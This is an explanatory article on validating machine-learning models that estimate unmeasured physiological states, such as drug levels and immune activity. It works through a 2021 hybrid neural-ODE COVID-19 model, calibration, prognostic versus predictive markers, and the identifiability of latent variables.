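# Clinical validation of machine-learning models that infer unmeasured physiological states

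## Why clinicians treat on quantities they have not measured

Some medical software estimates hidden states, which are quantities that nobody measures in the patient at the time of the estimate. One program uses age, weight, kidney function and yesterday's blood test to estimate how much antibiotic is in the blood now. Another uses routine intensive-care readings to estimate how strongly the immune system is responding to a virus. The models range from a few pharmacology equations to neural networks, and some combine the two. Clinical validation means finding out whether a clinician can safely start, stop or change a treatment based on such an estimate.

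Take a patient in intensive care with severe COVID-19, whose clinician is considering dexamethasone, a steroid that damps the immune response. An extreme immune response can wreck the patient's organs. A weak one can be just as dangerous if the patient also has a bacterial or fungal infection, and dexamethasone would weaken it further. So the choice turns on how active the immune system is, and no bedside monitor shows that. Qian, Zame and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Expert ODEs into Neural ODEs*, describe this dilemma in presenting their model, which infers immune activity and drug levels in COVID-19 patients. (ODEs are ordinary differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time.)

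Clinicians can measure C-reactive protein (CRP), which the liver releases into the blood during inflammation. The test is widely available, but CRP rises for many reasons. *When to initiate immunomodulatory therapy in sepsis* (Wen and Huang, 2026), a review of immune treatment for organ failure caused by infection, lists the site of the infection, the microbe, the patient's other illnesses and the time of sampling among the factors that affect CRP levels. A high CRP might reflect an uncontrolled antiviral response, which is a reason to give the steroid, or a new bacterial pneumonia, which is a reason to hesitate.

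The mismatch is even clearer with tocilizumab, which blocks the signalling protein interleukin-6. Clinics rarely measure interleukin-6, according to *Do All Critically Ill Patients with COVID-19 Disease Benefit from Adding Tocilizumab*, so clinicians go by CRP here too. They have not agreed on which CRP level should prompt treatment, and proposed cut-offs include 7.5 and 15 milligrams per decilitre.

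Choosing a dose raises the same problem. *Individualising drug therapy in intensive care* (Hannam and Anderson, 2026) explains that intensive-care patients differ greatly from one another, and that failing kidneys or a failing liver can let a drug build up. According to figures cited in *Model-Informed Precision Dosing* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2026), roughly 30% of intensive-care patients with sepsis are underdosed with antibiotics and 26% are overdosed.

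Anaesthetists cannot measure the concentration of propofol, the standard intravenous anaesthetic, in real time while keeping a patient asleep, according to *Development of extended pharmacokinetic models for propofol*. Many use a pump that relies on a model to aim for a chosen concentration. *Target-Controlled Infusion*, whose sales figures end in 2013, reports that such pumps were approved or available in at least 96 countries and used on millions of patients a year. An anaesthetist can usually tell within minutes if the estimate is badly off, because the patient stirs or the blood pressure drops, whereas a clinician dosing an antibiotic or an immunosuppressant may wait days for a sign.

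How far anyone can check an estimate depends on what sort of hidden state it is, and hidden states fall into three classes.

### Measurable, but not measured now

The simplest example of an unmeasured quantity is a drug's level between two blood draws. For many drugs, a hospital can order an assay (a laboratory measurement of a substance or a cell function in a sample) at any time. In therapeutic drug monitoring, clinicians use these assays to keep a patient's drug level inside a target range. They may look at the peak (the highest concentration after a dose), the trough (the lowest, just before the next dose) or the exposure, which is the area under the curve of concentration over time (AUC) and measures how much drug the body has encountered overall.

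*Drug Dosing During Continuous Renal Replacement Therapy in Critically Ill Patients* recommends dosing the antibiotic vancomycin by AUC rather than by trough alone for serious infections with the resistant bacterium MRSA. Measuring an AUC directly takes a series of blood samples, but wards mostly have only one or two, so someone has to calculate the AUC from those.

The usual tool is a population pharmacokinetic model: equations for how a drug moves through and leaves the body, with the typical values and the spread between patients. The simplest version, for a single injection, is

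$$C(t)=\frac{D}{V}\,e^{-(CL/V)\,t}$$

where *C* is the concentration at time *t*, *D* is the dose, *V* is the volume the drug seems to spread through, and *CL* is the clearance, the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug per hour. The AUC comes out as *D*/*CL*. Real models add covariates such as weight and kidney function, which shift the typical values.

In an invented example, a typical patient with a volume of 50 litres and a clearance of 5 litres an hour receives an injection of 1,000 milligrams. The model predicts a level of 20 milligrams per litre straight after the injection and about 6 after twelve hours, with an AUC of 200. If the twelve-hour assay instead reads 11, halving the clearance to 2.5 reproduces that reading almost exactly and doubles the AUC to 400. Bayesian forecasting combines the population model with the patient's own assays, so its clearance estimate will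 normally lie between 2.5 and 5. The estimate will be near 2.5 if clearance varies a lot between people and the assay is precise, and nearer 5 if clearance hardly varies or the assay is noisy.

Model-informed precision dosing means choosing the next dose from an estimate like this. Le and colleagues explain one advantage: a single drug level is often enough, and clinicians need not wait for steady state, the point at which every dose produces the same rise and fall. Another advantage is that anyone who doubts the estimate can check it by drawing blood.

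### Measurable only in a research laboratory

Drugs often have to work outside the blood. An antibiotic for tuberculosis has to reach the lung, where its concentration can differ from that in blood plasma, as van der Feltz, Wen and colleagues (2025) stress in *Studying intrapulmonary pharmacokinetics for tuberculosis treatment*. The concentration of dexamethasone can also differ between plasma and lung tissue, and hospitals do not routinely measure it in the lung.

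Researchers can measure a drug in the lung, but the procedures are invasive. Surgeons can take tissue during an operation that the patient needs anyway. The laboratory then usually grinds up the tissue, so it can't tell where in the tissue the drug was. At the end of open-chest surgery, surgeons can also insert a microdialysis probe, which has a semi-permeable membrane and can track the drug's concentration over time. More commonly, a doctor passes a tube into the airways, rinses part of the lung with saline and sucks the fluid back. This lavage is so unpleasant that researchers normally do it only once after a dose.

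Even the lavage result is partly an inference. The saline dilutes the fluid that lines the lung, so the laboratory uses urea to estimate the drug's original concentration, assuming that urea concentrations are equal in lining fluid and plasma. Extra urea leaks in from blood and tissue during the rinse, which makes the estimated volume of lining fluid too high and the estimated drug concentration too low.

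Type I interferons, the proteins that cells release to switch on antiviral defences, are another example. They circulate in tiny amounts. A laboratory can count the molecules of one of them with an ultrasensitive test or measure the activity of a handful of genes that interferon turns on. Nombel, Perret and colleagues (2025) report in *Profiling type I and II interferon responses reveals distinct subgroups* that the two approaches contradict each other in some patients, apparently in part because a different interferon turns on some of the same genes. Laboratories have no consensus on routine use, but the hospital laboratory in Lyon where several of these researchers work has run a gene-based score routinely since 2018. In most hospitals the tests are still only for research, though that could change.

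### No agreed measurement at all

A model may report "immune activity" or "immune status", but the immune measurements available in hospitals capture several different things. A patient with sepsis may have too few lymphocytes, monocytes (another type of white cell) that no longer display fragments of microbes to other cells, or cells that barely react when stimulated in a laboratory. Wen and Huang argue against collapsing these into a single label of immunosuppression, and point out that severe inflammation and suppressed immunity can occur in one patient at the same time. It is hard to see how a single number from low to high could describe that patient correctly, and treatment aimed at the wrong half of the problem may do harm.

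Transplant doctors face the same difficulty. The body may reject the organ if immunosuppression is too weak, but too much leaves the patient open to infections and cancer. Doctors would like to know the "net state of immunosuppression", but Gardiner, Chemaly and colleagues (2025) write in *Use of the QuantiFERON Monitor Assay to Predict Clinical Outcomes* that there is no standardised way to quantify it. Some of them work for the manufacturer of the assay, which makes the admission more convincing. The assay stimulates a blood sample and measures the interferon-gamma that its cells release. Without a standardised measure, doctors set doses by drug levels, time since the transplant and the patient's history of infection and rejection. Drug levels can be measured, but they do not show how far the drug has suppressed the patient's T cells, as *Gamma‐Glutamyl Cysteine Ligase Activity as a Proxy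 for Human T Cell Function* makes clear.

A developer can avoid this problem by defining the state as something measurable. If "immune response" means the concentration of type I interferon, a research laboratory can check it, and Qian and colleagues tie their innate immune response to interferon in this way. The risk is that a clinician will take "immune response" to mean much more than one family of proteins.

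### What agreement with measurement means

Calibration is how well a model's estimates and their stated uncertainty agree with later measurements. For example, dosing software might estimate a drug level of 12, with a 90% range of 9 to 15. Over many patients, about nine in ten later assays should fall inside the software's ranges. If only six in ten do, the ranges are too narrow and clinicians will trust the estimates too much, even if the errors average out to zero.

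External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a place or period it was not built on. This matters because models tend to perform worse on patients who differ from those they were built on. A model of newborns is no use for an older child. For patients on continuous dialysis, *From Intelligent Operating Room to Smart ICU* (Azamfirei, Oiaga and Pui, 2026) lists the membrane, flow rates, filter life and the gap between prescribed and delivered treatment among the factors that change drug exposure. Two hospitals can easily differ on all of them.

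Both checks require little more than extra samples for a drug level in blood, but they require a bronchoscopy or an operation for a level in the lung. "Immune activity" has no agreed assay, so nobody can do either check on an estimate of it. Developers can only test whether the model predicts something else, such as the next day's CRP, which is the proxy the clinician wanted to improve on.

### Predicting death and choosing treatment

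Even a well-calibrated estimate may be no help in deciding whom to treat. Imagine a trial of 400 patients in which chance decides who gets a new drug. Beforehand, the laboratory measures two markers, A and B, in everyone, and on each marker half the patients in each arm are high and half are low. These are the (invented) deaths per 100 patients:

| Marker | Patients | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths prevented |
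|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| A | Low | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| B | High | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| B | Low | 35 | 35 | 0 |

Marker A is prognostic, meaning it indicates how a patient will fare whatever the treatment. Clinicians can use it to forecast reliably who will die, but not whom the drug will help, because the drug prevents 10 deaths per 100 patients in both groups. Marker B is useless for forecasting death in untreated patients, but clinicians should check it before prescribing because it is predictive, meaning it indicates which patients a given treatment helps more than the alternative.

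Without the column of deaths among untreated patients, the drug would seem to work best when A is low, because 10 in 100 treated patients with low A die, against 40 in 100 with high A. This is why the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's glossary page *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* (2016) warns that studies of treated patients alone generally cannot distinguish prognostic markers from predictive ones. The estimate of immune activity in the COVID-19 patient could easily behave like marker A. Patients with the strongest immune response might die most often without benefiting more from a steroid than other patients do.

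The distinction is less clear in practice than in the table. Most markers are both prognostic and predictive to some degree, as *Distinguishing prognostic and predictive biomarkers* acknowledges. The classification also depends on whether one compares the number or the fraction of deaths prevented. The drug prevents the same number of deaths whether A is high or low, but that number is a fifth of the deaths when A is high and half of them when A is low. Conversely, a drug that prevented the same fraction of deaths in everybody would save more lives among patients at high risk, so a marker of risk alone could still help in rationing a scarce or toxic drug. Even a predictive marker may not change treatment, because if the drug helps all patients, but some more than others, clinicians will probably give it to everyone unless side effects or cost outweigh the benefit for some of them.

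### Four questions to ask of an estimate

A clinician who is about to act on a hidden state needs answers to four questions.

1. **Could the data determine the state?** In the dosing example, a clearance of 2 with a volume of 61 litres also gives a level of about 11 at twelve hours, but an AUC of 500 instead of 400. No number of repeat assays at hour twelve would separate the two. This is a failure of identifiability, which is whether the available data could fix a quantity's value even if there were unlimited data of that kind.
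2. **Does the estimate agree with measurement?** Calibration and external validation belong here, wherever an assay exists.
3. **Does acting on it help patients?** Software can estimate a drug level perfectly and steer it into a target range that makes no difference to survival.
4. **Do clinicians use it well?** They may ignore a good estimate, or follow a bad one when their own judgement or other evidence should have overruled it, which is overreliance.

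A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Hospitals can investigate all four for a drug level in blood using ordinary methods. The question about measurement has no direct answer for "immune activity", so the case for acting on the estimate must depend much more on whether patients do better.

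## A model that infers immune activity and drug levels in COVID-19 patients

All four questions apply to the latent hybridisation model, a COVID-19 model that Qian and colleagues presented in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. It is "latent" because it contains hidden variables, and a hybrid because it joins equations from pharmacology to neural networks. The model is now a historical example, but it is useful because its equations are short enough to read one by one and the paper shows the inferred curves of individual patients.

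The model was meant to link pharmacologists' equations to the measurements available in hospitals. In their conference slides, Qian and colleagues explain that these equations describe quantities that can be measured in a laboratory but not on a ward. Clinicians do have other measurements, such as CRP, but these depend on too many other factors for the equations to cover them.

### The five expert variables

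Two pharmacologists at the drug company Roche designed the equations, which build on a published prototype model of the immune response to the coronavirus. They describe five "expert variables":

| Symbol | Quantity | What a laboratory could measure |
|---|---|---|
| *z*₁ | Innate immune response (the fast, general defence) | Type I interferons |
| *z*₂ | Dexamethasone in lung tissue | Drug level in a lung sample |
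| *z*₃ | Dexamethasone in plasma | Drug level in blood |
| *z*₄ | Viral load | Amount of virus in a sample |
| *z*₅ | Adaptive immune response (slower, aimed at this virus) | Cytotoxic T cells |

Each equation gives the rate at which one quantity changes, and every *k* is a positive coefficient that sets the speed of one process. For the innate immune response, Qian and colleagues write

$$\frac{dz_1}{dt}=k_{IR}z_4+k_{PF}z_4z_1-k_Oz_1+\frac{E_{max}z_1^{h_P}}{EC_{50}^{h_P}+z_1^{h_P}}-k_{Dex}z_1z_2$$

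The first term represents the virus triggering the immune response, and the second represents the response amplifying itself while virus is present. Immune cells die at the rate *k*<sub>O</sub>*z*₁. The fraction represents a pathological feedback in which immune activity increases itself without any virus. This feedback levels off at *E*<sub>max</sub>, reaches half that value when *z*₁ equals *EC*₅₀, and rises more steeply when the exponent *h*<sub>P</sub> is larger. The last term represents how dexamethasone in the lung dampens the response.

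The virus and the adaptive response follow

$$\frac{dz_4}{dt}=k_{DP}z_4-k_{IIR}z_4z_1-k_{DC}z_4z_5^{h_C},\qquad \frac{dz_5}{dt}=k_1z_1$$

The virus multiplies, and both arms of the immune system kill it. The parameter *h*<sub>C</sub> sets how sharply the killing increases with the adaptive response. The equation for *z*₅ has no term that lowers it, so the adaptive response cannot fall in this model.

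For the drug, the equations are

$$\frac{dz_3}{dt}=-k_3z_3,\qquad \frac{dz_2}{dt}=k_3z_3-k_2z_2$$

In the model, each dose raises the plasma level of dexamethasone, which then decays exponentially. All the drug that leaves the plasma enters the lung, which it then leaves at a rate set by *k*₂. This is a drastic simplification, because in patients the liver also removes dexamethasone from the blood.

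### From hidden variables to routine readings

Five variables cannot account for everything that an intensive care unit records. Qian and colleagues therefore add more hidden variables, which have no medical names, and let neural networks do the rest:

$$\frac{dz^m}{dt}=f^m(z^m,z^e,a;\theta^m),\qquad x=g(z^e,z^m,a;\gamma),\qquad y=x+\varepsilon$$

Here *z*<sup>e</sup> stands for the five expert variables together, *z*<sup>m</sup> for the extra ones and *a* for the treatments. The network *f*<sup>m</sup> gives the rate of change of the extra variables. The network *g* turns all the hidden variables into the patient's true physiological values *x*, such as CRP or heart rate. The recorded measurements *y* differ from *x* by a random error *ε*. Training adjusts the networks' weights, *θ*<sup>m</sup> and *γ*. The expert variables can influence the extra ones, but *z*<sup>m</sup> does not appear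 in the expert equations.

Training produces one set of coefficients and weights for all patients, so in the model they differ only in their treatments and their starting state *z*(0) at admission to intensive care. That state is unknown, so the model begins with a prior, a probability distribution over its possible values. For the two dexamethasone levels, Qian and colleagues chose an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.01, because patients seldom have the drug in their bodies on admission. For the immune responses and the viral load, they chose a looser prior with a mean of 10. They based this choice on how much patients vary and on the fact that these quantities cannot be negative, not on interferon measurements.

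If every patient starts near zero and has the same *k*₂ and *k*₃, the latent hybridisation model's curve for lung dexamethasone depends almost entirely on the times and sizes of the doses. Two patients on the same schedule get practically the same curve, even if one has a failing liver. The curve is therefore closer to a dosing record than to a measurement of the patient. A population pharmacokinetic model would at least let clearance differ between patients.

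### How the model is fitted

The exact probability of each possible starting state, given a patient's record, is too hard to compute. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution *Q*, here a normal distribution whose mean and spread come from another neural network, the encoder. The encoder reads the patient's measurements and treatments backwards in time. The computer then draws a starting state from *Q*, solves the equations forward from there, converts the result into predicted readings and compares them with the real ones. Training adjusts all the weights and coefficients together to maximise

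$$\mathrm{ELBO}=\mathbb{E}_{z(0)\sim Q}\big[\log P(Y\mid A,z(0),\Theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0)$$

ELBO stands for evidence lower bound. *Y* is the patient's recorded measurements, *A* the treatments, *Θ* all the shared coefficients and weights, and *P*₀ the prior. The first term is large when the starting states that are likely under *Q* lead to readings close to the recorded ones. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that grows as *Q* differs more from the prior.

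The only patient data in this formula are routine measurements and treatments. A curve for *z*₁ could be badly wrong without worsening the fit, provided that *g* and the extra variables compensated for the error in the predicted readings. The scale of *z*₁ is arbitrary because the fit uses no interferon assay.

The normal distribution in *Q* also treats the uncertainty about each starting value as unrelated to the uncertainty about the others. In an appendix, Qian and colleagues tried a more flexible distribution on simulated patients and got better uncertainty estimates for future readings. They kept the normal distribution in their main comparisons to keep the comparison with other methods fair.

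### What the tests scored

The real-data test used the Dutch Data Warehouse, a database that by March 2021 held the records of 3,464 critically ill COVID-19 patients. Qian and colleagues kept the 2,097 whose stay lasted more than 2 but less than 31 days. They trained on up to 1,000 of them, tuned on 97 and tested on 1,000. For each test patient, the model received the 24 hours of readings before the first dose of dexamethasone, or the first 24 hours in intensive care if the patient never got the drug, and predicted the later values of 27 variables.

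The error is the root mean squared difference between predicted and recorded values, so lower is better:

| Method | 100 training patients, next 24 h | 1,000 training patients, next 24 h | 1,000 training patients, next 72 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent hybridisation model | 0.633 | 0.511 | 0.691 |
| Weighted average of expert equations and neural ODE | 0.707 | 0.599 | 0.713 |
| GRU-ODE (fully learned) | 0.722 | 0.601 | 0.711 |
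| Neural ODE (fully learned) | 0.662 | 0.650 | 0.996 |
| Expert equations alone | 0.718 | 0.713 | 0.993 |

At 24 hours with 1,000 training patients, the hybrid's error is about 15% below that of the next best method, and the standard deviations (0.02 and 0.05) are small enough to take the gap seriously. At 72 hours the advantage shrinks to 3%, which is within the spread. The abstract focuses mainly on small training sets, but with 100 patients the printed standard deviations exceed 0.5 for both the hybrid and its closest rival. If those figures are right, the 100-patient results are very weak evidence that the hybrid is better. The advantage is more convincing at 250 patients, where the hybrid scored 0.605 and the next best method 0.649.

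The 27 variables include CRP, temperature, lactate and creatinine, but also some that staff decide, such as the oxygen fraction, the ventilator pressures and whether the patient is lying face down. The score therefore partly reflects how well the model predicts what doctors and nurses will do, which is different from tracking an immune response.

The 27 do not include interferon or any dexamethasone level. The test did not compare estimates of immune activity or lung dexamethasone with assay results in any patient.

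The better forecast is still weak evidence in favour of the hidden curves. The neural ODE had 20 hidden variables, as many as the hybrid (5 expert ones and 15 extra), so the expert equations probably did contribute something. But they could improve a forecast merely by describing sensibly how a dose wears off. One way to find out would be to replace them with arbitrary equations of the same size and see whether the accuracy drops.

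Qian and colleagues ran a simulation that could have tested the hidden curves directly. They generated artificial patients from the same five equations, added 2 to 8 extra hidden variables, and deleted half of the daily measurements at random. Because the patients were simulated, their true immune activity was known at every moment. But the reported results, including those in the appendices of the June 2021 preprint, measure only how well the model predicted future measurements, not how close the inferred *z*₁ or *z*₂ came to the true values.

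The simulation also made the task easier by giving the hybrid the correct form of the expert equations, the correct prior and the correct number of extra variables. Success under those conditions would have been a minimum requirement for trusting the curves, and it would not have shown whether the hybrid works when the equations are wrong.

### Patients A, B and C

To show how the model might support decisions, Qian and colleagues plot the measured CRP of three patients next to the inferred immune activity and lung dexamethasone. They chose the patients to represent three treatment patterns, and inferred the curves from the first five days of readings.

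Patient C represents the 12.2% of patients who received dexamethasone according to the guidelines. At first, CRP was moderately high and inferred immune activity was high. Both fell together as the patient received a dose every 24 hours. A clinician would expect this, so the immune curve adds little to the CRP.

Patient B represents the 28.0% who received the drug outside the guidelines. CRP was very high on admission, and both CRP and inferred immune activity fell after two doses in quick succession. After the drug wore off, the expert equations predicted a rebound, and CRP did rise again. Qian and colleagues attribute the second rise to the rebound. That is possible, but a new bacterial pneumonia would also have raised CRP. An interferon assay during the second rise would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

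Patient A represents the 59.8% of patients who never received dexamethasone. CRP started moderately high and peaked about 100 hours after admission. Qian and colleagues remark that a clinician might well have started the drug at that point, but the model predicted that immune activity would fall without it.

A clinician deciding at hour 100 whether to withhold the drug would not have had all the readings behind this forecast. The curve for patient A draws on five days (120 hours) of readings, including about 20 hours from after the peak. A fair test would be to forecast immune activity in many untreated patients using only their readings up to hour 100, then count how often it fell. That count requires an assay of immune activity.

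The clinician would also want to know how much of the forecast depends on patient A's own data. In the expert equations the adaptive response only grows, so it eventually overwhelms the virus. In an untreated patient, that leaves only cell death and the pathological feedback acting on *z*₁. With an exponent *h*<sub>P</sub> of 2, as in the simulation, the equations imply that the feedback can sustain immune activity only if *E*<sub>max</sub> is at least twice *k*<sub>O</sub> times *EC*₅₀. Otherwise immune activity dies away in every patient, whatever the readings. In the simulation all three coefficients were 1, so it always died away. The patient's data can shift the timing of the fall, but the forecast that immune activity will eventually fall may come only from coefficients that all patients share.

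Even a correct forecast that patient A's immune activity would fall is not enough to justify withholding dexamethasone. As Qian and colleagues note in an appendix, the randomised RECOVERY trial found that dexamethasone reduced deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators or oxygen, and treatment guidelines recommended it for them. To give up that average benefit for such a patient, the clinician would need evidence that the forecast is predictive (it shows whether the drug will help) and not just prognostic (it shows how the illness will progress). Even if patient A's immune activity was going to fall anyway, it is quite possible that dexamethasone would have helped by making it fall sooner. Only a randomised comparison could rule that out, and researchers have run such trials for simpler immune signatures.

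The account of patient A ends with the curves and gives no outcome.

### The case for showing hidden variables

Qian and colleagues still have reasons to show these curves. A model that combines 27 readings with known pharmacology might do better than CRP alone. It can also simulate different treatment plans, which is not possible with a CRP result, and its output is in terms that clinicians already reason with.

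Qian and colleagues take that last point further in the appendix on medical importance. They argue that many predictive models never reach the ward because clinicians get only a list of which inputs mattered, and that a mechanistic explanation will increase clinicians' trust and speed up adoption. This is probably true, but the added trust is also the danger, because a curve labelled "immune response" would look just as persuasive if it were wrong. Their paragraph on potential harm covers only a user who sets out to make patients worse, which they rate as very unlikely because the users are clinicians. Harm is more likely to come from a conscientious clinician who follows a mistaken curve.

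Whether the curve can be trusted depends on whether the expert equations are correct, which Qian and colleagues openly assume. They name two ways the equations could fail. An equation might have the wrong form, such as a straight line where the true relationship is curved, and they point to existing techniques that could fix this. The five variables might also depend on something outside the set, a problem they call more challenging and leave to future work.

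The second failure is the main concern because it affects patients with a second infection, for whom the steroid decision is hardest. The expert equations include the virus but no bacteria or fungi. If a bacterial infection raises a patient's CRP, the model can assign the rise to its unnamed extra variables, and *z*₁ then does not reflect the immune response to the new infection. Or it can assign the rise to *z*₁, and the new infection then looks like a stronger reaction to the virus, which favours giving the steroid.

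Hussain, Krishnan and Sontag (2021) were less willing to commit to one mechanism. In *Neural Pharmacodynamic State Space Modeling*, which studies the blood cancer multiple myeloma, they argued that in medicine, unlike in physics, nobody knows the exact mechanism of disease and treatment response. Their model holds several candidate mechanisms and weighs them according to the patient's current state. Its hidden variables have no names, so clinicians are less likely to misread them but also have less use for them. Hussain and colleagues only conjecture that these variables capture the burden of disease.

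### Later models and what they were checked against

The recovery test missing from the 2021 simulations is feasible, at least on a small scale. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (2026) describes one for a different hybrid, based on the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey, a system far simpler than a patient. The test used noisy, sparse simulated data and measured how accurately the neural part recovered time-varying interactions that the data did not show directly. A network with a single layer of two neurons recovered them more accurately than a much larger conventional one.

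Among recent intensive-care models, the Latent Dynamics Model for sepsis is the most similar to the COVID-19 model. *Combining machine learning and physiological network models for sepsis prediction* (Backes, Tsanda and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theoretical model in which organ cells and immune cells are two layers of coupled oscillators. Organ cells oscillating in step represent a healthy patient, while a split into groups with different frequencies represents organ failure. The two most important parameters are *σ*, the strength of the coupling between the layers, and *β*, which represents biological age and chronic illness. A neural network uses each patient's record to estimate how *β* and *σ* change over time.

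The parameters' names need some caution here too, because the path moves from hour to hour and a patient's age and chronic illnesses don't change that fast. Backes and colleagues acknowledge that neither parameter corresponds to anything directly observable.

They tested the model on 63,425 patients in MIMIC-IV, an open database of American hospital records. They checked it against sepsis labels and the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 24, but not against any immune assay. The organ-failure estimate does not use the immune layer's output. For sepsis within the next six hours, the model reached an area under the ROC curve of 84.08%, which is roughly the chance that it ranks a septic case above a non-septic one.

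Backes and colleagues also ran the control experiment that would have been informative for the COVID-19 model. They replaced the oscillator model with a small ordinary neural network that contained no physiology, and the result was 84.07%. The physiology made no difference to the forecasts. Separate training runs forecast about equally well but placed patients differently in the space of *β* and *σ*, and Backes and colleagues warn against treating any one run's picture as definitive. This is direct evidence that a model can forecast well without determining the hidden state. Qian and colleagues drew their three patients' curves from a single trained model, so a reader cannot tell whether a second run would have produced the same curves.

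Models built on molecular data can be tested more directly, because gene activity in immune cells is measurable. In *An immune world model for multiscale forecasting and therapeutic hypothesis generation*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a model that predicts how immune cells change after a drug, a signalling protein or a genetic edit. The model was developed largely by a system of AI agents. One test used 12 donors' blood cells, which a laboratory had exposed to dozens of signalling proteins for 24 hours. The correlation between predicted and measured changes in gene activity was 0.495, compared with 0.462 for a simpler statistical method. In another comparison, the model performed only as well, on average, as a baseline that predicts the mean response to each condition.

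Cui and colleagues also tried to predict which cancer patients would respond to anti-PD-1 drugs, which release a brake on T cells. Using the state of all the immune cells, they reached an area under the curve of 0.92, compared with 0.54 from the proportions of cell types alone. The 95% intervals were wide, at 0.79 to 1.00 and 0.29 to 0.79 respectively. They leave larger patient cohorts, calibrated uncertainty and laboratory tests of the drug combination they propose based on the model for future work.

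## When the data can determine a hidden state

Separate training runs of the sepsis model forecast equally well but assigned the same patients to different hidden states. The records may have been too few or too noisy to determine the states, or perhaps no number of such records could. Loman and Baker (2025) distinguish these two possibilities in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*. A quantity is structurally identifiable if unlimited perfect data would determine it, and practically identifiable if the finite, noisy measurements available are enough.

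Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, give a formal definition. Suppose that

$$\frac{dX}{dt}=F(X;f,p),\qquad Y=H(X)$$

where *X* is the full state, *Y* the part that someone measures, *p* a set of unknown numbers and *f* a set of unknown functions, such as those a neural network learns. An unknown is structurally identifiable if every choice of *p* and *f* that produces the same *Y*(*t*) gives it the same value. The idea carries over to the unmeasured part of *X*. So to prove that a hidden state is not identifiable, it is enough to find two versions of a model that agree on every possible measurement and disagree on the state.

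### A drug level inferred from its effect

Suppose a clinician injects a dose *D* and can observe only the drug's effect *E*, which is proportional to its concentration *C*:

$$E(t)=s\,C(t)=s\,\frac{D}{V}\,e^{-kt}$$

Here *s* is the potency (the effect per milligram per litre), *V* the volume the drug spreads through and *k* the rate at which it disappears. Take a dose of 6 milligrams and two invented sets of values with the same *k*:

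| | Volume | Potency | Level just after the dose | Effect just after the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 60 L | 0.5 | 0.1 mg/L | 0.05 |
| Version 2 | 120 L | 1.0 | 0.05 mg/L | 0.05 |

The effects are equal at the start and stay equal because both decay at the same rate. More frequent or more precise readings of the effect can't distinguish the two versions, and neither can other doses, because the record depends only on the ratio *s*/*V*. A single blood assay can distinguish them, even with a 10% error, because one version's level is always twice the other's.

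A more realistic effect curve that levels off at high concentrations would not necessarily remove the problem. In the usual formula, *E* = *E*<sub>max</sub>*C*/(*EC*₅₀ + *C*), *EC*₅₀ is the concentration at which the effect is half its maximum. Halving both the concentration *C* and *EC*₅₀ leaves the effect *E* unchanged, so the curve determines the concentration only if *EC*₅₀ is already known.

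Both versions predict the same effect for every dose, so a clinician who adjusts the dose to reach a certain effect can use either. But the choice matters if the drug becomes toxic above 0.08 milligrams per litre, because version 1 estimates that the patient's concentration is above that limit and version 2 does not.

The COVID-19 model has no volume in its drug equations. In Qian and colleagues' formula for dexamethasone in plasma, the variable rises by the size of each dose, so a 6-milligram dose adds 6 whether the patient is small or large. The variable is therefore an amount of drug, and comparing it with a concentration measured in the laboratory requires a volume from another source.

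### Immune activity without a unit

The immune variable *z*₁ in that model has a more serious problem. Choose any positive number *c* and define a new variable, *w* = *cz*₁. Multiplying the original equation by *c* gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=(c\,k_{IR})z_4+k_{PF}z_4w-k_Ow+\frac{(c\,E_{max})\,w^{h_P}}{(c\,EC_{50})^{h_P}+w^{h_P}}-k_{Dex}\,w\,z_2$$

This has exactly the same form as before, with three coefficients rescaled. The virus and the adaptive response also depend on *z*₁, but dividing *k*<sub>IIR</sub> and *k*₁ by *c* leaves both of their curves as they were. The neural networks can undo the change by dividing the weights on their immune input by *c*. The full list of changes is short:

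| Part of the model | Change |
|---|---|
| Immune activity, including its starting value | Multiply by *c* |
| *k*<sub>IR</sub>, *E*<sub>max</sub>, *EC*₅₀ | Multiply by *c* |
| *k*<sub>IIR</sub>, *k*₁, network weights on immune activity | Divide by *c* |
| Everything else, including every predicted reading | None |

With *c* = 100, an immune activity of 8 becomes 800, but the predicted CRP, temperature and lactate do not change, and neither does the forecast under any treatment plan.

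Something must still make the software print 8 rather than 800. If *EC*₅₀ is free to vary, it is the prior on the starting values. Rescaling does not affect how well the model fits the readings, so only the penalty for departing from the prior depends on *c*. For an exponential prior with a mean of 10, the relevant part of that penalty is

$$-\log c+\frac{c\,m}{10}$$

where *m* is the average inferred starting value before rescaling. This is smallest when *cm* = 10. Training therefore pulls the average starting value towards 10, whatever the patients' interferon levels were.

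A score of 20 would then mean roughly "twice the average of the training patients at admission". If a hospital retrained the model on milder patients with half as much interferon on average, a patient who had scored 20 would now score about 40, even if the curve tracked interferon perfectly. Under a rule to start dexamethasone above 25, this patient would be treated with the retrained model but not with the original.

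Qian and colleagues omit *EC*₅₀ from their list of unknown coefficients, so they may have held it constant. Doing so would rule out the rescaling, but the unit of immune activity would then depend on the value chosen for *EC*₅₀, the level at which the pathological feedback reaches half its maximum. In their simulation the constant was 1, and with a value of 2 an equally good fit would show twice as much immune activity. Whether or not *EC*₅₀ was fixed, a treatment threshold has no meaning as a level of immune activity until someone compares the inferred curve with an assay. A hospital could freeze one trained version of the model and study how patients above some cut-off fare, but this would validate only that version's score.

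The drug equations are also ambiguous because the rate at which dexamethasone leaves the plasma (*k*₃) can be swapped with the rate at which it leaves the lung (*k*₂). Suppose the true value of *k*₃ is 0.2 per hour and that of *k*₂ is 0.1 per hour. Swapping them halves the lung level at every moment and makes the plasma level decay half as fast. Doubling *k*<sub>Dex</sub> restores the drug's effect on immune activity, and the networks can reconstruct the old plasma curve from the new variables. Loman and colleagues would call such rates locally but not globally identifiable, because the data rule out nearby values but not a distant alternative. Two plasma assays after a single dose would usually show which pair of rates is right.

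### Good fits with wrong hidden states

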